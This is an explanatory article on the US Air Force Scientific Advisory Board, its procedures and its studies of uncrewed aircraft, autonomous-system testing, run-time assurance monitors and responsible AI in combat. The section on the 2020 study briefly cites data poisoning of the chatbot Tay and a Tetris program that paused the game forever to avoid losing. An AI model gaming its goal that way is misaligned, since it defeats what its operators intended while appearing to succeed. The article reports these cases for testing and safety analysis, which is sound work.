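# The US Air Force Scientific Advisory Board and its studies of autonomy and trusted AI

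## The Board, its members and how it produces a study

The Department of the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board is a committee of outside scientists and engineers that advises the leaders of the department's two services, the US Air Force and the US Space Force. It dates from 1944. It spends most of its effort studying questions that the Secretary of the Air Force selects and reviewing work at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). Over eighty years its subjects have ranged from missile guidance to the disposal of Herbicide Orange. A smaller group of its studies covers uncrewed aircraft, unintended behavior in autonomous systems and the responsible use of AI in combat.

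Those studies use a few engineering terms. Automation is a machine carrying out a task by rules fixed in advance, as an autopilot does when it holds a heading. Autonomy is a machine choosing its own actions, within limits people set, in situations that nobody scripted. For example, an autonomous aircraft might find its own way around a radar its planners did not know about. Verification is checking that a system meets its specification, and validation is checking that the specification fits the real need. Both get harder as a machine becomes more autonomous, because nobody can list every situation to test in advance.

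### Origins

General Henry "Hap" Arnold, who led the Army Air Forces in the Second World War, founded the Board in 1944 as the Scientific Advisory Group. He appointed his scientific adviser, Theodore von Kármán, as chair. According to Surf Wiki, a mirror of Wikipedia, Arnold wanted the group to assess the Axis powers' aeronautical research and advise on what a future US Air Force should work on. The group produced *Toward New Horizons*, which the Board says set many of the early Air Force's research goals. The group became the Scientific Advisory Board in 1946.

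For its first decades the Board worked largely through standing panels, each covering a technical field. The Board's list of past studies includes many of their reports, such as the Nuclear Panel's 1962 report on Project Orion, a plan to drive a spacecraft with atomic explosions, and the Information Processing Panel's 1975 report on machine translation. By the early 1980s the Board had replaced these panels with teams that form for one study and then dissolve, which makes it easier to match people to a question. The Board's advice on autonomy therefore came from a different panel for each study.

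The Board took its present name in 2022. Its older reports appear under its previous name, the US Air Force Scientific Advisory Board.

### Legal status

The Air Force Scientific Advisory Board is a federal advisory committee, a group that includes outsiders and advises a US agency under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. It has no power to make decisions, and only salaried officers and Air Force employees can act on its recommendations. Under the 2022 charter posted on its website, the Board is a "discretionary" committee, which means that the Secretary of Defense set it up and no statute requires the Pentagon to keep it. The Board expires two years after each filing of the charter unless the department renews it.

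The Board may not advise on individual procurements. For example, it can study how the Air Force should test learning software, but not which company should supply it. The charter also bars any assignment that would require a member to take part personally and substantially in a procurement.

Meetings are in principle open to the public, unless classification or other limits on release close them, and anyone may send in a written statement. The Board's meeting of January 19, 2016 ran from 8:00 a.m. to 4:00 p.m. but was open to the public only until 8:30 a.m., according to the notice in Justia's *Department of the Air Force 2015* (2015), a collection of official notices. Both days of a March 2025 meeting were closed, according to the notice in the Federal Register (2025). Two notices are a small sample, but they suggest that outsiders will have to rely on the written report to learn how a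 panel reached a finding.

### Members

The Air Force Scientific Advisory Board's parent committee has at most 20 members, and only they vote on findings and recommendations. Under the bylaws the Board adopted on November 10, 2014, subcommittee members, consultants and invited participants from AFRL or the wider Air Force can also work on a study and join in the deliberations.

Members are reimbursed for travel but receive no pay. They serve as special government employees, a legal status for part-time advisers that puts them under federal ethics rules. They come from industry, national laboratories, universities and federally funded research and development centers, which are laboratories outside the government that do long-term work for it. Up to five retired generals may serve at once. According to the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board's *Member Selection Process*, most members hold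 a doctorate and work as researchers or technical managers. Current federal employees are ineligible according to that page, although the charter allows their appointment.

Anyone may nominate a candidate for the Board under rules that the Department of the Air Force (2026) last amended in April 2026. A selection board of Air Force officials and the Board's own leaders chooses among the nominees. Staff then search the House and Senate lobbying registers for each name, and lawyers check the file. The list goes to the Secretary of the Air Force, then to the White House liaison office, and then to the Pentagon, where only the Secretary of Defense or the deputy secretary can make the appointment. After that approval, and before the oath of office, Air Force lawyers review each new member's confidential financial disclosure and ethics declaration. The April 2026 amendment removed a step in which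 a diversity office reviewed the list. Terms last one to four years, with annual renewal, and members normally serve no more than two consecutive terms.

### Independence and the defense industry

The Board describes its advice as independent, but many of its members work for organizations that depend on defense funding, so the advice can be independent only in a fairly narrow sense.

Under the rules, members give their own best judgment "without representing any particular point of view", free of conflicts of interest and outside the chain of command. An unpaid professor can tell the Secretary that a favored program will fail without taking the risk that a colonel would. The Board has less freedom over what it studies, because the Secretary chooses the questions. The Air Force also helps run the Board. The Board's Military Director, a serving officer from the Air Force's acquisition office,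 appoints the head of the Board's staff and sits on its executive committee along with the Air Force's chief scientist.

The Board is less independent of industry. Some of the 14 people the Air Force named to it in July 2026 come from the missile and electronics maker RTX, Sandia National Laboratories and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, and several once held senior posts at Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman or AFRL, according to Smith (2026) in *DAF Names 14 Scientific Advisory Board Members*. The new vice chair, Patrick Stadter, directs missile-defense programs at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, according to a press release from the laboratory. That same week, Executive Gov, the trade site that published Smith's article, ran a headline about a $199 million Air Force contract for Stadter's laboratory.

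Mark McDaniel, an appointee whose career has been in law, education and aerospace policy, has described the job in a way that fits poorly with the rule on points of view. *Strong Applauds Mark McDaniel Appointment to Air Force Scientific Advisory Board* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Dale Strong, quotes him as saying that technology from Alabama could play a critical role for the Air Force and Space Force, "and I look forward to being a voice for that."

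The Board's safeguards against conflicts of interest are disclosure forms, the duty to report service on other boards, recusal, and the bar on procurement advice. They work best when a member's employer is bidding for a particular contract, and are less effective against broader conflicts. For example, a member whose company builds uncrewed aircraft cannot advise on who gets the order, but the company would still benefit if the Board found that the Air Force needs many more uncrewed aircraft. Whether that member should step aside is a judgment call, and the bylaws do not require the Board to publish recusals.

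One argument for accepting the arrangement is that the work needs a security clearance and close knowledge of military systems, and most people with both acquired them by building those systems or working in government-funded laboratories. A majority vote among members from rival companies, laboratories and universities also dilutes any one employer's interest, though not an interest they share, such as a larger research budget. Readers can therefore reasonably give somewhat more weight to findings that go against the interests of members' employers, such as a finding that a technology is not ready, than to calls for more investment.

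### How a study runs

The Board's bylaws give the fullest public account of the procedure. A study that the Board votes on one summer begins about a year earlier, when its staff and the Military Director send a call for topics across the Air Force. The executive committee sorts the replies, usually at the summer session that year. The committee consists of the chair, the vice chair, up to three other members and the two Air Force officials already mentioned. It can merge, rewrite or reject topics.

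For each remaining topic, the committee drafts terms of reference, a document that sets the study's question and scope. The major commands, the large organizations that run the Air Force's flying, training and supply, comment on the drafts and rank them. After receiving the rankings, the committee recommends a set of studies, typically three, and some alternates.

The Secretary of the Air Force can then accept the committee's list, replace any item on it or add others, and must approve the final terms of reference. The number of studies varies. Inside Defense found four in the terms of reference for 2024, including "War Winning Weapons" and "Protecting Critical Technology". The panel has to answer the question in its terms of reference, so a study may leave out a danger only because the panel wasn't asked about it.

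The chair then picks a study chair and vice chair and fills the panel, which may include people from AFRL and serving generals. Work formally starts at the winter meeting with briefings from Air Force leaders. The Board usually visits an operational base in spring, and panels keep collecting information until the summer session, where they finish their results. The bylaws do not include a step for panels to run their own experiments or tests. A study is expert judgment on evidence from other people, much of it from the organizations whose programs it covers.

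At the summer session, the panel briefs the parent committee on its findings, and the committee debates and votes on them. Panels have no authority to speak for the Board, so the findings are not official until that vote. A majority of the parent committee makes a quorum, and a majority of those present carries the vote. With all 20 seats full, 11 members could meet and six could adopt a finding. These numbers can be smaller because the quorum calculation excludes members who are recused or lack the right clearance.

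After the vote, the briefing goes to senior leaders who ask for it. The panel's written report follows, and goes to Air Force leaders only after a security review. Members generally may not present results at conferences or to the press. Outsiders can look for reports through the Defense Technical Information Center, the Pentagon's document archive, which may require registration. Many recent reports are public only as abstracts of a page or two, which give the panel's conclusions without the reasoning a reader would need to check them.

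The Military Director monitors what the Air Force does about each of the Board's recommendations, and Department of the Air Force rules require an official to keep a current list of every recommendation and the Air Force's final position on it. Researchers could use that list to answer most questions about the Board's influence, but the rules do not require the Air Force to publish it. The public can, however, request the Board's records under the Freedom of Information Act.

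### What has changed since the bylaws

The Board's bylaws, which are twelve years old, differ in places from its posted charter, which is four years old. Under the bylaws, the Board reports directly to the Secretary and the Chief of Staff of the Air Force, and its chair normally serves three years. Under the charter, it reports to the Secretary of Defense through the Secretary of the Air Force, and its leaders serve one or two years. The charter presumably prevails because it is newer and comes from a higher authority.

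The subcommittees changed more. The four in 2014 covered vehicle systems, information systems, defense systems and basic sciences. The 2022 charter has five, covering aeronautics, space, emerging science, commercial technology, and command, communications and intelligence systems. It lists artificial intelligence among the fields of expertise for two of them, emerging science and the command and intelligence group, but no subcommittee has autonomy as its main subject.

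The Pentagon's May 2024 renewal, announced in the Federal Register's *Renewal of Department of Defense Federal Advisory Committees* (2024), kept the cap of 20 members, the terms of service and the rule against pay. The notice does not cover subcommittees or cost. For the 2026 renewal, Govly's *Renewal of Department of the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board* (2026), a summary on a site for government contractors, again lists up to 20 members. It gives an estimated annual cost of $3,873,592, compared with $840,622 in the 2022 charter.

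The newer figure is more than four and a half times the older one, but the two do not count the same things. The newer one includes personnel, while the older one left out the Pentagon's own staff, which the charter put at 1.4 full-time posts. Salaries for one or two people cannot account for an extra three million dollars, so either the staff has grown considerably or the Pentagon now counts costs it used to book elsewhere.

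### The break of 2025 and 2026

The Board has lost its members before, in early 2021, when Lloyd Austin, then Secretary of Defense, ordered a review of more than 40 Pentagon advisory committees that effectively removed their members. Executive Gov (2022) reported that the Board waited 13 months to restart, with Nils Sandell as its 24th chair.

The second interruption began on March 7, 2025, when the Pentagon halted the work of most of its advisory committees for a 45-day review. The Board canceled its March 27 and 28 meeting, according to the Federal Register notice *Department of the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board* (2025). For the review, each committee's sponsor had to report how far the department had carried out the committee's recommendations and explain on a single page how its advice had benefited the country and fit the President's goals.

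On April 23 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ended the service of all members of the committees under review. In his order, the Department of Defense's *Concluding Service of DoD Advisory Committee Members* (2025), he gave "fresh thinking" as the reason and required that members be told by April 25. Sponsors had 30 days to propose replacements, but replacing the Board's members took nearly fifteen months.

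The Board most likely had no working membership in between, though the evidence does not prove it. The order let the deputy secretary keep individual members if national security required it. Maher (2025), in *Pentagon orders sweeping cuts of DOD advisory group members*, asked the Pentagon whether it had kept any and got no answer. No retained member of the Board is known, and the U.S. Air Force's news page on the Board has no entries between July 2024, when the Board got a new vice chair, and July 2026.

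The Pentagon, by then calling itself the Department of War, announced the renewal of the Board's charter on May 6, 2026. The Air Force's *Department of the Air Force appoints 14 members to Scientific Advisory Board*, published on July 20, lists 14 members, with Pamela Evans of MIT Lincoln Laboratory as chair. If those 14 are the whole parent committee, eight members make a quorum and five votes can adopt a finding.

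The Board's leaders have served on it before, Evans from 2022 to 2025 and Stadter from 2015 to 2022. Sandell, the former chair, is also among the 14. There is little public information about the members' backgrounds in AI. Stadter has worked on autonomous systems. Evans served on a Board panel about collaborative combat aircraft, which are uncrewed aircraft meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, according to *Lincoln Laboratory’s Pamela Evans appointed chair of Air Force Scientific Advisory Board* (Gaines, 2026). The Air Force's announcement doesn't list anyone's field of expertise, so it doesn't show whether the other members have a background in AI.

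The Air Force did not announce any new studies along with the names. Writing on December 1, 2026, Gaines expected the Board to study topics critical to the department but did not name any studies.

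## Studies of uncrewed aircraft in service and in development, 1996 to 2015

Between 1996 and 2015 the Board completed four studies of uncrewed aircraft that the Air Force was already flying or building, so the panels could examine crash records, control stations and working squadrons as well as plans. The summary volumes of the 1996 and 2003 studies are public in full. The 2010 study is available through a public abstract and a leaked copy of the report. Little is available on the 2015 study beyond what the Board's chair told reporters.

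### The 1996 study and its evidence

In 1996 the Air Force had one new reconnaissance drone, Predator, in service and a larger one, Global Hawk, under construction. A third, DarkStar, was in testing, and the first DarkStar built had already crashed. The Chief of Staff asked the Board which combat missions uncrewed aircraft could take on at lower cost or with less risk to people, and what technology they would need.

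The Air Force Scientific Advisory Board's *UAV Technologies and Combat Operations* (1996) summarizes the work of five panels, which covered airframes, sensors, weapons, human factors and operations. It lists 22 possible missions, from jamming to refueling. The panels thought most of the technology was ready for a first generation of aircraft. They advised the Air Force to proceed through a series of demonstrations, with attacks on enemy air defenses as an early combat role.

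The panels were less satisfied with how people and aircraft would work together, but their evidence was uneven. They had reviewed several programs and talked to government and industry experts, but nobody kept a central record of accidents, and they admitted that much of what they had heard was anecdotal. Their firmest number came from a 1994 audit by the Air Force Inspector General, which found that only 3 of 110 programs complied with the Pentagon's rule on designing systems around their users. The audit supports the panels' concern, which is useful because a human-factors panel might be expected to want more human-factors work.

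### Dividing the work between people and machines

The 1996 study sorted the ways people and machines share work into five categories:

- Manual: a person does the task unaided, such as servicing an aircraft.
- Augmented: powered controls or sensors extend the person's strength or senses.
- Tele-operated: a person controls the machine from a distance.
- Supervised: a computer directs the task while a person oversees it.
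- Independent: the machine acts, repairs itself and learns with as little human intervention as possible.

These categories apply to tasks, so one aircraft can fall into several. It might navigate under supervision but need a pilot to land it by remote control. Engineers use the term "function allocation" for the choice of who or what does each task.

The panel found that programs had neglected this choice. DarkStar's designers set out to automate everything from taxiing onward, while Predator needed a pilot for every takeoff and landing. Some programs planned on trained pilots, and others assumed that any soldier could operate the aircraft like a truck. Designers based these decisions on assumptions. The panel saw little evidence that human-factors specialists had contributed substantially to the design work in the programs it reviewed.

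The panel wrote that designers too often assumed they should automate everything they could. Automating the easy tasks leaves a person with the hard ones, often after hours with little to do. Automation also moves human error elsewhere, such as to the programming before a flight. The panel wanted the Air Force to compare the options for each task by their chance of success, the time available to respond, the cost and the state of the technology. Engineers would then test the result in simulations, including some with people at the controls.

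The panel asked for a program to develop a systematic method of function allocation, and for contracts with binding, measurable standards for human performance. It also proposed an experimental control station and a test aircraft, perhaps an F-16, that could fly with anything from full human control to full autonomy.

### Keeping the ability to intervene

The panel concluded that "trained and proficient pilots" should staff the control stations and be able to intervene in both the flight and the mission. It argued that nobody can anticipate every malfunction, enemy action or change of orders, and that people are better than machines at reasoning about new situations. It wanted the Air Force to review this advice as experience with automated flight grew.

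Having a remote pilot does not ensure that someone can intervene effectively. The pilot can't feel the aircraft move, sees only what the sensors send back, and may have grown bored or too trusting of the automation. If the designers didn't plan for intervention, the pilot has to improvise, perhaps by moving points on the aircraft's programmed route.

The panel said the Air Force might normally require a person to authorize the release of a lethal weapon, but might let a machine fire at a ballistic missile in its boost phase, the short period after launch when the engines are still burning, because a person could not respond in time. By the panel's design figures, an interceptor traveling at 2.5 kilometers per second would need a minute to reach a target 150 kilometers away. If the enemy missile's engines burned for 90 seconds, that would leave 30 seconds to detect the launch, confirm it and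 decide whether to fire.

The panel described this as an option the Air Force might choose, but did not recommend it. Still, the argument from speed would apply equally to air combat, where the target may have a crew and a mistake would be worse. The panel did not say how little time is too little for a person, or how reliable the machine should be before it gets the authority.

### Why tests cannot cover every failure

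In its discussion of testing, the panel also argued that engineers can work through what happens when any single part fails but cannot do the same for multiple failures, because the number of combinations grows too fast. It gave no figures for this growth.

Suppose an aircraft has 1,000 components that can each fail. There are then 1,000 single failures to check, 499,500 pairs (1,000 × 999 ÷ 2) and 166,167,000 triples (1,000 × 999 × 998 ÷ 6). A simulator that ran one test a minute without stopping would need about 347 days for the pairs and about 316 years for the triples.

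Engineers can skip many combinations of failures because most parts do not affect each other. Multiple failures are also rare if parts fail independently. If each component had a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing on a given flight, two or more would fail on about one flight in 20,000, and three or more on about one in six million. But failures in war are often not independent, because one missile fragment can destroy several parts at once. The panel also pointed out that an intelligent enemy would be trying to make the mission fail.

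The panel was right that testing cannot cover everything, but a combination of failures that no engineer foresaw may baffle a pilot too. Later Board panels also considered run-time assurance, an automatic safeguard that monitors a system while it operates and switches to a trusted fallback before the system breaks a safety limit.

### Autonomy and crashes in 2003

By 2003 Predators were carrying Hellfire missiles, and ten types of uncrewed aircraft had flown in the invasion of Iraq. The Board now studied which tasks suited uncrewed aircraft, how to divide missions between them and crewed aircraft, and what technology to develop next. According to the study's briefing volume, members consulted more than 40 organizations, including the aircraft's manufacturers. The panel on mission management also visited squadrons at Nellis and Beale Air Force Bases. Its members included Greg Zacharias and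 Mica Endsley, who both later wrote *Autonomous Horizons* reports for the Air Force.

*Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in Perspective* (2003), the main volume of the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board's study, counted an aircraft as autonomous only if it could plan its own response to a situation it had not been programmed to handle. By that standard, the aircraft of 2003 were heavily automated but had very little autonomy.

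Predator's crew controlled it remotely, with help from an autopilot. Global Hawk mostly followed scripts that planners had written before takeoff, including responses to some emergencies. The panel thought neither method would work for large numbers of aircraft, because people can watch only so many displays and scripts can't cover every event. A typical Global Hawk plan already took about 8,000 mouse clicks and was easy to get wrong. In one accident, a programming error made a Global Hawk taxi too fast, the kind of preflight mistake the 1996 panel had warned about. The panel thought that having one operator control four or more aircraft, which many people expected to happen, was far beyond the state of the art.

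The panel listed the slogan "Automate what you can automate, leave the rest to the human" among the most damaging myths about uncrewed aircraft. It cited three decades of research linking that approach to poor performance and crashes. It also collected figures on mishaps with significant human-factors problems:

| Aircraft | Mishaps with human-factors problems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pioneer | 55 of 93 | 59% |
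| Predator | 16 of 21 | 76% |
| Global Hawk | 1 of 3 | 33% |

Three Global Hawk mishaps are too few to support a conclusion, but the Pioneer and Predator figures show that human-factors problems played a part in most of those aircraft's mishaps, though not that they were the sole cause. The panel went further and blamed the vast majority on badly designed controls and displays, but it did not explain how it had distinguished the effects of bad design from those of poor training.

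More autonomy would create new testing problems. Existing fault-detection methods generally assumed only one failure at a time. The study's vehicles panel expected future uncrewed aircraft to need 500,000 to one million lines of flight-critical software (code whose failure could destroy the aircraft), compared with about 100,000 for crewed aircraft. Some of that software might respond differently to identical inputs, so passing a test once would prove less. If several aircraft made decisions together, engineers would have to certify them as one system, and nobody had a method for that. The panel recommended modular software, so that a change to one part would not require retesting everything.

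The mission management panel most urgently recommended redesigning the existing control stations, which it believed could sharply reduce losses within a year. It also asked for two permanent test facilities and for realistic simulations with operators at the controls. Some of this repeated the 1996 advice, and the Board acknowledged in its 2003 report that little had happened on mission management since then.

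The 2003 panel questioned the Air Force's rule that only rated aviators could operate its uncrewed aircraft, and found little data to support it. In one simulator study, even people who were not pilots flew a Predator about as well as experienced pilots who were new to it. The panel still wanted people to be able to step in, but thought that flying skill would matter less as autonomy grew.

### The people behind remotely piloted aircraft

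The Board's 2010 study examined how to operate the next generation of remotely piloted aircraft in irregular warfare, or conflicts with insurgents and other forces outside regular armies. According to its abstract, 70 percent of the manning went to exploiting the data and maintaining the aircraft. Even if autonomy in the air halved the remaining 30 percent, which includes the pilots, total staffing would fall by only 15 percent. Software that helps analysts get through hours of video might well reduce staffing more than software that flies the aircraft.

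The panel also found that inflexible automation was adding to operators' workload. When an aircraft can only follow a script, someone has to rewrite the script whenever the mission changes. Control stations were still poorly designed, seven years after the Board had called for an immediate fix.

The full report, dated April 2011, was marked for official use only, but the website Public Intelligence obtained a copy. UAS Vision, a trade news site, quoted its findings that radio links were vulnerable to delays, lost connections and attack. Equipment to jam commercial satellite links was widely available. These problems weaken the 1996 advice on intervention, because a pilot on the ground can't take over an aircraft that no longer receives commands.

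### Adapting the fleet for defended airspace

The 2015 study examined whether uncrewed aircraft could be useful where an enemy has air defenses and jammers. When it began, the Board's chair, Werner Dahm, said the Air Force was taking a "strategic pause" to work out what kinds of aircraft it needed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scientific Advisory Board Launches RPA Study, Others*.

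Dahm summarized the results in Defense News' *A smarter deadlier UAV USAF looks at upgrades* (2015) and expected the full report to stay classified. The panel found that the Air Force could adapt its Reapers, the larger successors to the Predator, and its Global Hawks with radar warning systems, new munitions and equipment for working without GPS. Almost all of this was available off the shelf, but the extra weight would reduce flying time. Predators were not worth upgrading, and Dahm saw a use for them only as "chum" to draw enemy fire.

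More automation could also relieve operators and let the aircraft do things they could not yet do. But the panel had not tried to find out how much could be automated, so the study contains little about more autonomous aircraft.

Dahm thought modeling and simulation might bring the biggest gain. The Air Force needed simulations to work out tactics for defended airspace, but had been too busy flying missions to develop them. The 1996 and 2003 panels had also asked for more simulation, but in 2015 the Air Force still lacked this tool, which it would normally have built before sending such aircraft to war.

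### The 1996 forecasts thirty years later

The Board's panels did their best work when they looked for faults in existing programs. The human-factors panels of 1996 and 2003 found much the same problems, though they had almost no members in common, and crash data supported their findings. The panels' record is mixed on aircraft that had not yet been built, where they had to extrapolate.

The 1996 study's operations panel thought uncrewed aircraft might first demonstrate several combat missions in operations by 2005, including ground attack, jamming and air-to-air combat. Armed Predators were carrying out ground attacks by then. In 2003 the Board credited its earlier study with helping to prompt an experimental uncrewed combat aircraft, though this was the Board's assessment of its own influence.

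Air-to-air combat took longer to become a serious capability than a single demonstration would suggest, and the Air Force is only now buying uncrewed aircraft in quantity to fly with its fighters. Stassis (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*, reported that one of these collaborative combat aircraft had fired an AIM-120 missile from its internal weapons bay at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. The 1996 study had proposed that uncrewed aircraft use the same family of missiles before 2015.

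The 1996 study assumed that from 2015 to 2025 uncrewed aircraft could work either autonomously or alongside crewed ones. The Air Force is still some way from both. Singsit (2026) reports in *USAF receives FQ-42 Vengeance as CCA programme advances* that it received a production aircraft, the FQ-42, at Creech Air Force Base in September 2026. Trevithick (2026) reports in *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters* that the type was flying with crewed fighters that month, but that teaming trials had not yet begun.

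The planned numbers are growing quickly. In June 2026 the Air Force gave production contracts to Anduril and General Atomics and planned to buy more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade (Defense One, *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*, 2026). By September it wanted at least 500 by 2032 (Trevithick, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*, 2026).

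The 2003 warnings about software have proved more accurate than the 1996 timetable. Defense One reported that Anduril's work on semi-autonomous software delayed its prototype's first flight by months. In April 2026 a General Atomics prototype crashed after an autopilot program error, and its flight tests stopped for more than a month.

The Air Force also ordered the aircraft before choosing the software that will fly them. Three companies are competing to supply it, and the Air Force expects to choose by summer 2027. The 2003 panel criticized programs that left the operator's controls until after the aircraft were flying. The new arrangement carries some of the same risk, but it follows the panel's advice on modular software. The Air Force owns a common software architecture and has already used it to fly one company's software on another company's aircraft.

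## Studies of autonomous software and reviews of laboratory research

The Board's studies of uncrewed aircraft could draw on crash records and working squadrons. Two later studies, in fiscal 2020 and fiscal 2022, covered autonomous software in general, for which there was much less evidence to examine. The Board has published only abstracts of both. It also sees autonomy research directly when it reviews the Air Force Research Laboratory's work, but no findings about autonomy from those reviews appear to be public.

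### The 2020 study and its evidence

The fiscal 2020 study, "Understanding and Avoiding Unintended Behaviors in Autonomous Systems", drew on past cases, theoretical frameworks, software architectures and briefings, according to its abstract. One of the briefings is public. In *Briefing to the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board*, which the panel heard in February 2020, Wojton and Porter (2020) described how testers could help prevent unintended behavior. Both worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organization that serves the Pentagon. The slides present their views, not the Board's.

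Wojton and Porter listed some well-known failures and the lesson they took from each. Microsoft's chatbot Tay was an example of data poisoning, in which people deliberately feed a system bad data. A program that paused Tetris so that it could never lose was an example of badly defined goals. In three of the cases, people were supervising the machine: Patriot missiles that hit friendly aircraft, the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona. They concluded that supervision by an operator "isn't a panacea".

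Cases like these prove that a kind of failure can happen but can't show how often it does, because people remember failures and seldom write up days when nothing went wrong.

The briefing mainly argued that testers have to predict how a system will behave in situations they haven't tried, and that to do this they need to know what drives its decisions. The slides give the example of a vehicle that has to stay on a road. Testers might think it avoids the edge because of the contrast in color, when its laser sensor is actually detecting a rise in the ground. If every high-contrast edge in the tests was also raised, both explanations would fit the results. The vehicle could then pass every test and still drive off a road whose edge was clearly visible but flat.

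### Testing software that keeps changing

The panel recommended continuous development and testing, in which engineers keep updating and checking the software, including after the Air Force starts using it. To have 95 percent confidence that a system fails in fewer than one of every 1,000 uses, the Air Force would need 2,995 trials in a row without a failure, because a system with a failure rate of exactly one in 1,000 would have a 5 percent chance of getting through that many. If an update might affect any part of the system's behavior, the Air Force would have to start the count again.

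Modular software makes this easier, as the 2003 panel had also argued. Wojton and Porter also suggested releasing a system in stages. Troops would first use one limited capability under supervision, and the machine would do the less risky tasks unsupervised only after testers had collected data from the field.

They were much more doubtful about systems that keep learning on their own after the Air Force fields them. They compared the F-35 fighter with OpenAI Five, a program that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2. They estimated that the Pentagon's entire planned fleet of F-35s would have to fly for 200 years to collect as much experience as the program had used in training. A system that changes itself would also need continual recertification. As a starting point, they proposed copying the military's system for maintaining equipment, in which troops do quick checks, specialists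 do fuller ones, and upgrades for the whole fleet go through formal testing.

Simulation can supply thousands of trials cheaply, and the panel recommended data-driven simulation that includes adversaries. But a simulation that is accurate in some respects can still miss failures. In one of Wojton and Porter's examples, a system judges whether something is a threat partly by the angle of a gun barrel. Because the simulation never varies that angle, the test will miss the failure even if the simulated sensor is perfect. Wojton and Porter recommended checking simulated results against live ones and designing tests to prove the testers' model wrong.

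Simulated adversaries are a harder problem because they do only what their programmers thought of, while a real enemy will look for what the programmers missed. The figure of 2,995 trials is valid only if the trials resemble real use, and in war the enemy has strong reason to act in ways the trials did not cover.

### Run-time assurance

Because testing will always leave gaps, the panel also recommended run-time assurance, in which a monitor can hand control from the complex software to a trusted fallback. Engineers then have to prove safety in every situation only for the monitor, the fallback and the switch between them, which can be much simpler than the complex software.

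For example, suppose an aircraft must stay above 300 meters, and its fallback is a plain autopilot that pulls up. The aircraft loses 150 meters before it stops descending, so the monitor must hand control to the autopilot by 450 meters (300 + 150). If it does, the aircraft stays above the limit whatever the main software commanded.

The 150 meters depends on how fast the aircraft is sinking. If the fallback slows the descent at a constant rate *a*, an aircraft sinking at speed *v* loses *v*²/(2*a*) meters. With *a* at 12 meters per second squared, an aircraft sinking at 60 meters per second loses 150 meters. At 120 meters per second it loses 600, and the monitor would have to act at 900 meters. If the switch takes half a second, the slower aircraft falls another 30 meters and the threshold rises to 480. A single fixed threshold will be too low for steep dives or needlessly high for shallow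 ones, so a good monitor keeps recalculating the threshold.

The guarantee holds only if its assumptions are true. If the altimeter reads 100 meters too high, the handover happens at a true altitude of 350 meters and the aircraft sinks to 200 meters. The limit itself may be unsuitable, since staying 300 meters above sea level does not protect an aircraft from a 400-meter hill. The fallback may also be safe in peacetime but dangerous in war, when climbing could expose the aircraft to enemy radar.

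Run-time assurance suits flight safety much better than decisions about weapons, because some goals can't be turned into a limit. A monitor can measure altitude but not whether a vehicle on the ground is a lawful target. An aircraft could obey every limit and still attack the wrong vehicle, or circle until it ran out of fuel without doing its mission.

### Teams of people and machines

The 2020 panel recommended that the Air Force design and train human-machine teams jointly. With joint design, the Air Force would decide at the start of a program which tasks to give to people and which to machines, a question the 1996 panel had found neglected. Operators who trained with the machine would be able to learn its weaknesses before they depended on it.

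In Wojton and Porter's model, operators' trust in a system depends partly on how well they think they understand it and how well they think it performs. Operators can be wrong about both, so a team may rely heavily on a poor system or ignore a good one. Wojton and Porter wanted tests with representative groups of operators, ideally with the same people in each condition, so that differences between people don't hide differences between designs.

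The panel's remaining recommendation was about scaling up to large teams. Four aircraft form six pairs whose members might interfere with each other, and 100 aircraft form 4,950. Testing each aircraft alone reveals little about how the group will behave, just as a good model of one soldier may not predict what a platoon does. Wojton and Porter proposed building separate models of group behavior and checking them in live tests with several systems at once. They also warned against attributing every surprise in a group to its complexity, since some result from bad design.

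The five recommendations fit together reasonably well because each covers a gap that another leaves. But the abstract doesn't include a ranking or a standard for how much testing would be enough, and a program manager would need both.

### Responsible AI in combat

The fiscal 2022 study, "Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Supporting Combat Engagements", examined decisions that safety limits handle badly. Its premise, according to the abstract, was that AI should augment human judgment in lethal decisions. For example, an AI system might sort sensor data or suggest targets while a person remains responsible for the decision to attack.

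The panel recommended that the Air Force build infrastructure for AI and track where its data came from and what has happened to it since. It also recommended that the Air Force develop human-machine teaming, delegate authority to machines only within bounds while keeping records like a flight recorder's, and build a workforce that can do this work.

Provenance records help against poisoned data because investigators can trace a bad example to its source. They help less against unrepresentative data, since complete records for 10,000 images taken in the desert won't make a system reliable in a forest.

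A flight recorder helps people work out what caused a crash and can help prevent another. For AI, it is difficult to decide what to record. Wojton and Porter had told the 2020 panel that testers were used to recording a system's inputs and outputs, but would also need to record the decisions in between. A large neural network is a program that learns its behavior from examples, and even a full record of its internal calculations may not explain why it chose a target.

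The study calls for both "speed and scale" and careful verification, but these goals conflict. Suppose an AI system proposes 300 targets an hour and a person needs two minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take ten people working without a break. A single reviewer would have 12 seconds per target, enough time to approve it but probably not to exercise judgment. That person would still be formally in charge, much like the supervisors in the Patriot and Vincennes cases.

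The recommendations offer a partial solution. Common infrastructure can speed up testing because each program doesn't have to build its own, and bounded delegation lets the Air Force move quickly where the evidence is good and hold back elsewhere. For instance, a commander might allow a system to act alone against incoming missiles in a set area for one hour, but require a person's approval before it attacks anything with a crew. People then exercise their judgment mostly by setting the bounds beforehand.

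That would also cover the 1996 panel's case of a missile that a person has no time to stop. But it fits the idea of augmenting human judgment only loosely, because nobody judges the individual shot. The abstract does not specify how wide the bounds may be, and much of the dispute over autonomous weapons is about this question.

### Studies from 2023 to 2025

None of the studies the Board is known to have started after 2022 has AI in its title. The closest in subject is a 2023 study of developmental and operational testing, one of four listed in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Here's What USAF's Science Board Is Studying Now* (2023). Developmental testing checks whether a system works as designed, and operational testing checks whether troops can use it under realistic conditions. The published topic doesn't mention AI. *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems*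 (2023), from the National Academies, is a fuller public treatment of AI testing. Two of the Board's 2024 studies, "War Winning Weapons" and "Protecting Critical Technology", could have touched on AI, but their titles don't show whether they did.

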